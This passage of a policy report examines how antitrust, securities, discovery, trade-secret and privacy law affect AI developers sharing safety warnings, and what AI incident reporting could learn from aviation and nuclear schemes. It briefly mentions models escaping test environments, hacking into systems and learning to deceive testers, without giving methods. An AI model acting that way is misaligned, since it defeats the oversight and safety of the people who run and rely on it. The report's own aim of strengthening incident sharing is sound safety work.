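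Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on the subject, prohibits only agreements "in restraint of trade". A company that decides alone to delay a model doesn't break it, even if its rivals then decide to do the same for their own reasons.

Courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways. Some agreements are illegal *per se* (in themselves), usually those that fix prices, divide up customers or territories, or restrict output. A plaintiff who proves that such an agreement exists doesn't have to prove that it did harm, and good intentions are no defence. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks most forms of safety cooperation would probably survive that test.

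Information is competitively sensitive if a rival could use it to predict what a company will do in the market. Future prices, product plans, launch dates and details about particular customers all qualify. Exchanging them can support collusion even if nobody promises anything. Suppose Alder and a rival, Birch, are each considering a 20% price cut. A cut pays off if it wins customers before the other company reacts. If they tell each other their planned prices a month ahead, each knows the other can match a cut on the same day. A cut would then lower a company's income without winning it any customers, so neither company cuts its prices and customers pay more.

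Sharing launch dates can have the same effect. If Birch fears that Alder will launch in March, it has a reason to finish a better model of its own by then. If it learns that Alder won't launch until September, it can keep selling its old one through the summer. Antitrust law treats that loss of pressure as a harm to customers, though a safety researcher might welcome the extra months of testing.

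Passing information through an intermediary doesn't necessarily make the exchange lawful. Two federal appeals courts recently ruled on software that recommends prices to competing companies. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a law firm's review of the year, both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. Those cases were about prices, not safety, but they suggest that the FMF could not make an exchange of launch dates lawful just by acting as the go-between.

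Enforcers in the European Union can act without proving a formal agreement if they show that companies exchanged information or knowingly coordinated their conduct, according to Mayer Brown. EU rules also recognise that joint research can benefit consumers, especially when each company contributes something the others lack. A developer that sells in Europe therefore has to be at least as careful about sharing launch dates there, but has no obvious reason to worry more about sharing a jailbreak.

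### Four cases

The table applies these rules to four invented examples of what developers might do. No court has ruled on such a case, so the second column is an estimate of how a court would probably see each example.

| What the developers do | Likely treatment in the US | Main danger | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder sends its rivals a jailbreak | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Commercial details in the report | Leave out customers, costs and plans |
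| Alder warns that a model due in March can find unknown software flaws | Rule of reason, but the date is a weak point | Rivals adjust their own launches | Leave out the date |
| Several developers agree on a test for help with biological weapons | Rule of reason, probably lawful | The test shuts out smaller companies | Let outsiders take part, and let each company decide how to act on its results |
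| Several developers agree to delay their next models | Possibly illegal *per se* | Restriction of output | Let each company decide alone, or have the government require the delay |

The jailbreak report is the easiest case to defend under antitrust law because sharing it doesn't restrict what anyone sells or charges. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from autumn 2026, compares sharing model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and incident reports to sharing ordinary warnings about cyberattacks. It places discussions of model capabilities and release timing closer to an antitrust violation.

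This makes it harder to warn rivals about a dangerous capability. Leaving out the launch date helps only partly, since rivals can guess that a model in its final tests will launch soon. Waiting until launch day would remove most of the antitrust risk, but a rival whose model had the same capability would lose weeks it could have used to prepare.

A joint safety test could give the companies that design it an advantage over other developers. In the newsletter commentary *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. Google could easily afford a test that costs $5 million to run, but the cost could stop a start-up. The legal risk increases if the developers also agree not to release any model that fails, because that is an agreement to restrict output.

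Felstead examines delays most closely, using a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which developers would pause work on models that turn out to have dangerous capabilities. Developers that each decide for themselves to pause, perhaps under public pressure, run little antitrust risk. If they sign a contract to pause together, they run a considerable risk that a court will condemn it without weighing the benefits. Instead, each could sign up with the same auditor, who would tell all of them to pause when one company's model failed. The effect on output would be much the same as under a contract, but an independent auditor and fixed tests would give them a better case for the rule of reason. If a law requires the pause, obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

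Under the proposal, developers would also notify one another when they find a dangerous capability. Such a notice is an ordinary warning if the recipients are free to ignore it, but it becomes part of an agreement to restrict output if they have promised to pause when they receive one. Developers that want their warnings to be legally safe should therefore keep them separate from any promise about releases.

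OpenAI has made a public promise that could raise this problem. Its charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to agree to its help, and that could turn a lawful choice into an unlawful agreement.

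### Why uncertainty deters lawful sharing

Felstead is more concerned that companies can't be sure useful cooperation is legal than that the law forbids it. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs bring most of them and can collect treble damages (three times their losses) if they win.

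Treble damages can make even a small legal risk expensive. Suppose Alder's lawyers see a 2% chance that a court will find an exchange illegal, and that customers' losses would come to $500 million. Treble damages would then be $1.5 billion, so the expected cost is $30 million, plus the cost of defending the case. A company that gains little from warning its rivals will find that expense hard to justify.

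Companies could once rely on the agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which explained how the agencies would assess joint projects and set out "safety zones" in which they would normally not challenge them. One zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Felstead doubts that either zone would help frontier developers, presumably because so few companies do this work.

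The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They said the guidelines no longer reflected court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented. In February 2026 the agencies began asking the public what new guidance should cover, and listed information sharing as a possible topic. They were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement appears to have been published by early December.

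A narrower policy statement, issued by the two agencies in 2014, is still available. It says that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. It covers technical material such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, not prices, costs, customers or strategic plans. A jailbreak report is quite similar to this technical material. A warning that a model has learned to deceive its testers is less similar, and an agreement about release dates isn't similar at all.

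### Felstead's proposed reforms

Felstead proposes two changes to legislation and two measures that the agencies could take without Congress.

He would first widen the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984 and took its present name in 1993. Antitrust law still applies to joint research under the Act, but courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the agencies can limit damages to the actual loss. In the example above, that would reduce Alder's expected cost from $30 million to $10 million. Companies that win such a case may also recover their legal fees.

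The Act already covers much of what developers might want to do together, including testing models and exchanging research information. However, it protects only companies making or carrying out a contract, so an informal call between two companies' safety teams might not qualify. It also excludes agreements to restrict output, and exchanges about prices and sales that the project doesn't reasonably need. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

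His other proposed change to the law is an exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models, modelled on the one Congress created for cybersecurity in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted such a bill, which would protect any exchange of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce such a risk. This would give companies much more certainty than the research law, but much would depend on what counts as a "frontier model risk". If rapid progress itself counted, companies could claim that talks about slowing down were protected too. The draft partly addresses this by allowing the agencies to seek a court order against anticompetitive conduct.

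The agencies could also restore the 2000 guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety work, or issue a statement like the one on cyberattacks. Either would be quicker than legislation and easier to correct. But guidance describes only how the agencies intend to act. It doesn't stop a private plaintiff from suing, and the agencies can withdraw it, as they did in 2024.

Finally, a developer could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how the department would respond to a specific plan. The department can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Even after a favourable letter, it can still sue later. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided the procedure because they feared a non-committal answer, which would leave them more exposed than if they hadn't asked. But the procedure suits the FMF's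 agreement well, because the FMF could describe exactly what its members share and how they may use it.

### The dispute over a waiver

Anthropic asked the government for clearer guidance as early as 2024. Amodei went further in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for a narrow antitrust waiver, which Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes as permission for competing developers to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. He also cited the airline industry as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

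The two companies may disagree less than this suggests, because they were talking about different kinds of cooperation. OpenAI is probably right that developers can exchange warnings and build tests together under existing law. Anthropic had good reason to want protection before discussing a joint slowdown, because such a slowdown comes close to an agreement to restrict output.

Antitrust officials mostly opposed a waiver. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use both to keep competitors out. Mondaq also quotes Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don’t prohibit that kind of work". The officials' opposition makes a joint slowdown harder, but Kanter's view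 suggests that developers can share information about jailbreaks without an exemption.

The Justice Department was more open to issuing guidance. Stanley Woodward, who oversees its antitrust division, said in September that the administration was considering updating the 2014 cyber guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators by October, but they wanted a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

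The department has not promised to leave existing exchanges alone. In April 2026 a reporter asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, about the information that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share to stop rivals copying their models. He declined to discuss that case but said it was "something that we monitor in the AI space", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

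Private plaintiffs acted before the government did. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (also known as SpaceXAI), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

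The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and several executives publicly endorsing the same idea may not amount to one. But even if the plaintiffs lose, the suit has given other companies a reason not to ask in public whether a plan is lawful. The case concerns a slowdown, so it poses little direct threat to the sharing of jailbreaks. It could threaten that sharing indirectly if the plaintiffs obtain the companies' private messages to one another and find launch plans among the safety warnings.

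A bill from Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Adam Schiff (Democrat) comes closer to what information sharing needs. It would give AI companies a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Loss of control could cover the escapes that the FMF's published categories don't clearly include. Claims Journal reported in September, citing an unnamed source, that the bill had become part of the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating what else to add to the defence bill at the start of December.

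### Safety as a cover for collusion

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether competing AI companies would need special protection to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption, though many of those still wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doesn't name the experts or give the number on each side, so it can't show how common each view is in the profession. The experts were also asked about slowing releases, not sharing information, but those who think existing law can handle a joint slowdown would presumably see even less need for an exemption to cover jailbreak reports.

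One expert warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". In a well-known example, the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price when bidding for work, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because the rule of reason doesn't allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful.

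Another expert cited the case as a reason agencies and courts may be unable to weigh safety against a loss of competition. If so, developers can't defend a joint delay by showing that it made the public safer. They would need to show a benefit to competition, such as a more reliable product that customers want, or persuade a court that the delay didn't restrain competition.

Critics suspect something similar in AI. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the developers' request for an exemption "a ruse". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Critics can hold these views and still accept that the safety concerns are sincere, because a developer can fear its own technology and also benefit from rules that keep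 new competitors out.

Warnings about attacks give much less reason for suspicion. Alder can't easily raise prices or exclude a start-up by telling Birch about a jailbreak. But it could gain an unfair advantage if it and a few other large companies exchanged defences and refused to let smaller ones join. The FMF's plan to share with non-member companies would reduce that concern and improve safety.

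### Lawsuits, investors and customers

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and from outsiders, a process known as discovery. If the logistics company sued Alder over the break-in, its lawyers could ask for Alder's internal report whether or not Alder had shared it. Sharing still adds to the risk, because other companies would then have the warning in their files, where lawyers in unrelated cases might find it. If Alder also shared its lawyers' analysis, it could lose the privilege that normally keeps legal advice out of court. Alder can avoid most of this risk by sending a short factual account and keeping the legal advice separate.

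A warning also creates a legal risk for the companies that receive it. Suppose Birch reads Alder's report in February and does nothing, and in April Birch's own model escapes in the same way and damages a hospital's records. The hospital can argue that Birch knew about the danger. Some lawyers may therefore prefer that their company receive no warnings, though the same risk gives a company that does receive one a strong reason to act on it.

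In a memo on corporate use of AI dated 3 December 2026, the Justice Department accepted that unplanned behaviour by an AI system doesn't by itself make a company criminally liable, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). Prosecutors may also treat early detection and self-reporting as signs that a company's controls worked. This gives a developer a reason to tell the government about an escape, but it doesn't protect the developer from private lawsuits or settle what it may tell its competitors.

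Listed companies also must not mislead their investors. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim against Alphabet for describing certain data-security failures as a possibility after Google had already found one. A confidential warning to rivals about a serious AI incident could support a similar claim, because it would prove what the company knew and when. Sharing a warning in confidence doesn't usually oblige a company to announce it to the market, but employees who receive it could break the law by trading on it. The remedy is to have the same lawyers check the warning and the company's public statements.

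American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Alder could lose that protection by describing a training method to rivals who had no duty to keep it confidential. A confidentiality agreement solves most of the legal problem, but Alder would still have to prove misuse if a similar method later appeared in a rival's model. A rival that had been working on the same idea independently might have to prove that it didn't take the idea from Alder.

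Privacy law applies when a report contains information about people. Records of an attack may include names, email addresses and whole conversations, and European law often treats even an IP address as personal data. A company needs a lawful reason to share such data and should share no more than the purpose requires. It can usually replace the personal details in a jailbreak with invented ones without losing anything important. Warning a rival about a particular attacker is harder, because the rival needs details that identify the account and the company has to justify sharing them. A mistake could lead both companies to ban an innocent customer.

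Contracts with business customers can be stricter still. A bank may have made its AI supplier promise not to disclose anything about how the bank uses the model. The supplier might then need the bank's permission to describe an incident on the bank's system, even to another developer's safety team. Developers could avoid the delay of asking by writing permission to share anonymous safety findings into new contracts, but they would need their customers' agreement to change existing ones.

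### Which limits are real bars

Few of these rules forbid anything a useful safety warning has to contain. They most firmly prohibit agreeing to hold back products, coordinating prices or launches, and disclosing personal or contractually protected information without a lawful basis or permission. A jailbreak report can avoid all of these. A warning about an unreleased model is more difficult, since its timing may reveal a launch however carefully the company writes it. Discovery, securities law and the possible loss of trade secrets don't prohibit sharing, but they make it more expensive and call for careful drafting.

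The developers' own conduct supports this view. FMF members have exchanged vulnerabilities since 2025 without an exemption. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI publicly disclosed that their models had hacked into systems, which gave potential plaintiffs more information than a confidential warning would have. A developer that cites antitrust law as its reason for not telling rivals how a model escaped should be able to identify which part of the account the law forbids it to share. If it can't, and hasn't asked the Justice Department for a review letter, it is more likely protecting its reputation or its lead.

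## Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

American airlines and nuclear power companies have run information-sharing schemes for more than 40 years, even though, like AI developers, they have reputations to protect and lawyers who advise caution. The Frontier Model Forum cites both industries as sources of lessons for AI. Each scheme grew out of an accident that closely resembled an earlier near miss, which somebody had known about before the accident.

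### How aviation's scheme began

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

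The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and it recognised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

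### A report's route through NASA

Take a first officer who mishears an altitude, descends 1,000 feet too low and corrects the mistake before she meets another aircraft. She can report it online or on paper, which takes about half an hour. Air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators have their own versions of the form. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the rules in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens next:

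1. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still on it.
2. If it reveals a hazard that other crews could meet, such as a confusing chart, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix the problem. Urgent warnings go out as alert bulletins and the rest as "For Your Information" notices.
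3. The analysts combine reports about the same event, since the captain may have filed one too, and choose which ones to study in full. They may telephone the first officer to ask for more detail.
4. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries her name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. The strip is her proof that she filed.
5. The analysts remove anything else that could identify her or the other people involved. The report may then enter a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

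NASA keeps the identity of someone who files a safety report only long enough to ask them to clarify it. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA bars its analysts from ongoing employment with the FAA or an airline, although many are retired controllers or active or retired pilots.

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in the early days. In February 2026, a slower month, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. According to FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20% of reports reach the public database.

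The system is cheap to run. NASA's 2025 filing, *Supporting Statement*, gives a processing cost of about $3 million a year and an expected intake of up to 126,000 reports, or about $24 per report at that volume.

### What the protection covers

The first officer gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not ask NASA for her report or use it against her. If the FAA learns of her mistake another way, such as from radar, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. To get this second protection, she must have sent her report within ten days of the mistake, or of the day she became aware of it or should have. The mistake must also have been inadvertent, and she must have had no FAA finding against her in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence don't qualify.

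The waiver is worth most to a pilot who fears that somebody else noticed the mistake. Filing a report works like insurance, and the chance of discovery makes pilots more willing to report, just as it makes companies more willing to share in repeated dealings. The waiver adds little incentive to report a mistake that nobody else could have seen, so those reports depend on goodwill and on trust in NASA's confidentiality. The FAA states that nobody has breached that confidentiality since NASA took over.

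### Programmes inside airlines

By NASA's 2025 estimate, about 85% of the reports it receives now come from airlines, which forward reports their employees have already filed with them.

Many of those airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which the regulator takes part directly. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes how a committee with one representative each from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA reviews each report. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee and the airline can't use the report to discipline them, though they may have to complete some training. The committee rejects reports of reckless or intentional violations, and of what the FAA calls the "Big Five": crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and deliberate falsification.

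The committee can also recommend that the airline change its procedures. The airline may refuse, but the programme's manager must record why. That record makes it harder for a company to do nothing about a warning and later forget that it could have acted.

ASAP is voluntary, and any party can leave at any time for any reason. American and Delta both left for a while over concerns that pilots would be punished for what they disclosed, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. The article also reports that an inspector general called the programme "a missed opportunity" and found that the FAA had no central database of ASAP reports and was failing to look for trends across airlines.

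A separate scheme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), pools safety data from across the industry, including data that aircraft record in flight. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs it for the FAA and the airlines. According to NBAA (2017), a trade group for business aviation, operators who worry about privacy trust MITRE because it is a third party. An audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2021) reported that ASIAS had data from 41 airlines by September 2020, which the FAA said accounted for 99% of airline operations. But the FAA did not let its own safety inspectors see the national trends. Restricting access probably helped persuade airlines to contribute, but it also kept useful information from inspectors who could have acted on it.

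### What the reports achieved

Some effects are easy to trace. After one ASRS alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted cross that pilots found hard to see in bad weather. After another, the FAA corrected a chart that showed the wrong direction for a holding pattern. NASA also claims that ASRS contributed to larger changes, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. It concedes that nobody can know how many accidents its reports have prevented.

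Accident statistics don't settle whether information-sharing made flying safer. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits a joint government and industry team whose methods led to the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) program. But aircraft, training and navigation equipment were also changing, and there was no comparable country without such schemes to use as a control.

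Voluntary reports can't measure how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to file them. If crews at one airport report 10 of their 100 mistakes and crews at another report 16 of their 20, the second airport appears more dangerous although its crews made a fifth as many mistakes. Reports from air traffic controllers increased without a matching increase in mistakes when controllers got their own protected reporting programme, which passed copies to NASA. The Flight Safety Foundation found that controllers' reports rose from about 1% of NASA's annual intake to about 10% in 2010 and 2011.

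To estimate incident rates reliably, researchers need to survey a random sample (National Research Council, *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service*, 2009). NASA tried this, surveying more than 29,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004, but the council concluded that flaws in the survey's design made the results too unreliable to measure rates or trends (Wood, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, 2009). Similar flaws could make any future count of AI incidents unreliable.

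### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Several US systems for reporting or recording close calls already contained ample evidence of the danger.

In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) presented the evidence to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. People had filed an average of more than 18 reports a year about close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. The reports described many of the problems that later contributed to the collision, including helicopters flying too high. Tracking data showed far more encounters, with airplanes and helicopters coming within 500 feet of each other 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. They came within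 one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 390 times a month.

Early estimates of the risk conflicted because nobody had agreed on which definition to use. Helicopter operators often didn't know they had set off a collision warning in an airplane's cockpit. The Army's reporting system contained no reports of near misses in the area, and some controllers feared retaliation for raising safety concerns.

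NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* identifies the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to review the available data as part of the probable cause. It lists a lack of effective data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor. The board asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them and tell the crews or operators involved soon after each one. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the FAA failed to act on warnings from its own local controllers.

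The crew of TWA 514 died because one airline had not shared a warning with others. Before the 2025 midair collision near Washington, many warnings had reached national databases, but nobody with the power to move the helicopter route treated them as a reason to move it.

### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island led the nuclear industry to set up a system for sharing safety information. It resembles the 2025 collision more than the crash of TWA 514, because several people knew about the danger and tried to warn others.

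On 24 September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators cut back the emergency cooling because a misleading gauge reading made them think the system had too much water. After about 20 minutes, they worked out what was happening and shut off the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the mistake did no serious damage.

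Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, saw how much worse the event could have been. In February 1978 one of them, Bert Dunn, wrote a memo urging the company to tell its customers not to cut off emergency cooling in such a case. The memo passed between departments that disagreed about the advice, and the company sent no new instructions to the plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also investigated the event but had not effectively warned other operators.

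On 28 March 1979, the same type of valve stuck open on another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its operators misread the same kind of signal and made the same mistake. This time the reactor was near full power and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by John Kemeny, pointed out that Dunn had given his warning 13 months earlier.

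The main obstacle was that nobody had the job of deciding which events mattered, writing instructions based on them and checking that every plant had followed those instructions. Secrecy and competition mattered less, since Dunn wanted to share the warning and his company's customers would have benefited from it.

### How INPO puts pressure on its members

The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, and every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO's staff do a job that nobody did in 1978, reading event reports from all the plants, picking out the serious ones and sending recommendations to the other plants. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant to check whether it has acted on the recommendations.

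The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like and bring ideas back to their own plants. After each visit, INPO gives the plant a rating from 1 (the best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, which makes managers more willing to be frank with the team.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, explains why a private rating can have so much force. INPO discloses the ratings to the chief executives at their annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its rating. Those peers care because, as Rees's title suggests, a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

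Financial incentives add to the pressure. The industry's mutual insurer requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. American law also requires every reactor owner to help pay for a very costly accident at anyone else's plant, so each utility has a financial reason not to ignore unsafe practices at the others.

The NRC backs this system with its power to close plants. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how important that power is. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and this peer pressure soon forced out the company's top executives.

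American reactors have run much more reliably since INPO began. They produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had a strong financial reason to keep their plants running, so INPO isn't responsible for all of the improvement.

### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a cavity in the reactor's steel lid. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, held back the pressure. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water much as Three Mile Island did.

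The industry already had the information it needed to prevent this. French operators had found cracks in similar nozzles in 1991, and American operators had received warnings about acid corrosion in the 1980s. Staff at the plant had seen deposits on the lid and rust in the air filters. An NRC task force concluded later in 2002 that the NRC, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up adequately on past experience. The NRC had also let the plant's owner postpone an inspection by several weeks. In 2006 the owner agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that its employees had misled the NRC.

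INPO's teams had visited Davis-Besse repeatedly over those years, but their pressure hadn't led the plant to fix the leak. A visiting team sees what managers show it and what it thinks to look for, and it has less reason to search a plant with a good production record. The auditors and embedded evaluators that AI developers have promised to admit could also overlook a problem that the company's own staff have come to accept.

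### How AI developers compare

The table sets the main features of the two schemes beside the FMF's sharing agreement.

| Feature | Aviation (ASRS) | Nuclear power (INPO) | AI (FMF agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reporters | Anyone in aviation; more than 10,000 reports a month | All American nuclear operators, several dozen at first | Six companies |
| Who reports | Individuals | Companies, and visiting teams that look for themselves | Companies |
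| Protection from punishment | The FAA waives fines and suspensions for honest mistakes | Ratings stay private, but the NRC can still punish | Rivals accept limits on use; no government waiver |
| Neutral recipient | NASA | INPO, which the industry funds | The FMF, an industry body |
| Regulator behind the scheme | The FAA, which licenses pilots | The NRC, which can close a plant | None in the US that licenses models |
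| Rivalry over the information | Low | Low | High for capabilities, lower for jailbreaks |
| Agreed definition of an event | Only partial, as the 2025 collision showed | Detailed reporting criteria | Three broad categories that don't clearly cover incidents |

Only six companies belong to the FMF, but thousands of people work on their models and could file reports under a scheme like ASRS. At present, an engineer who notices that a model slipped out of its test environment can tell her managers, but other developers hear about it only if the company chooses to tell them. Under such a scheme, she could tell a neutral body herself. Rivals might still guess which company she worked for, because there are so few, but they wouldn't learn which engineer had written the report.

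### What developers could copy

ASAP offers a better model for protecting that engineer than NASA's waiver does. A pilot mainly fears losing her licence, so the FAA can encourage her to report by promising not to take it away. An AI engineer has no licence and instead fears that her employer will dismiss her or sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The developers could sign an agreement, as airlines do, not to discipline anyone for an honest report, and could release their staff from confidentiality for reports made through a designated channel. They wouldn't need a regulator's permission.

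A neutral recipient would also be fairly easy to create. Money probably isn't the obstacle, since the FMF has already allocated more than three times as much to research as NASA spends each year processing ASRS reports. Finding staff who understand frontier models and don't work for a developer may be harder. The recipient would also need much better security than ASRS, which handles reports of errors such as misread altitudes.

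Developers could agree on definitions straight away. They might, for instance, define an escape as any unauthorised connection from a test environment to an outside system, whether or not the model did harm there. A definition that required harm would leave out near misses. Existing public records have this gap. Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from AI systems already in use.

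The most useful practice for AI developers to copy may be following up on reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a mechanism for receiving reports doesn't create the capacity to act on them. INPO's teams check whether plants have used a warning, and ASAP managers record why an airline rejected one. Checks like these would have made Dunn's memo much harder to lose. Forum members could keep similar records of what each of them did after receiving a jailbreak report, and let an outside auditor read them. This would reveal little about their models.

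Developers could even imitate INPO's annual meeting. The leaders who signed the White House Accord have already agreed to meet regularly on standards, and an independent body could rate how well each company handles incidents and disclose the ratings at those meetings. The ratings would have to come from people who had seen inside the companies. Nuclear operators let other operators' engineers into their plants, but AI developers are unlikely to let competitors' engineers into their laboratories, so independent evaluators would have to do this work.

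### What they could not copy

The most important difference between these industries and AI is rivalry. When the industry founded INPO, most electricity companies had a monopoly in their own region, so a better-run plant in Ohio took no customers from one in Pennsylvania. Pilots also give away nothing valuable by admitting that they misread a chart. An AI developer, however, may lose part of its lead by describing a new capability. INPO survived the arrival of competition in many American electricity markets in the late 1990s, which suggests that an established scheme can withstand some rivalry. But those companies had been sharing information for nearly 20 years by then, and they sold an identical product.

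AI developers also can't, on their own, create the legal and financial pressure behind INPO. They could found a mutual insurer that required members to share information, but an insurer needs some idea of how often accidents happen and what they cost, and nobody has that for frontier models. The companies also can't give themselves a regulator with the power to shut them down. Without one, a developer that performed as badly as Peach Bottom could ignore its peers for as long as its customers stayed.

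Nuclear plants and airliners stay in service for decades, so a lesson about a valve remains useful for a long time. AI developers replace their models within months, so a report on a model's failure may arrive after its successor has gone on sale. Lessons about test networks, alarms and staff should last longer, because those change more slowly than models. A scheme that copied aviation would therefore do best to start with reports of models escaping from test environments.

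## Lessons from cybersecurity, hospitals and chemicals

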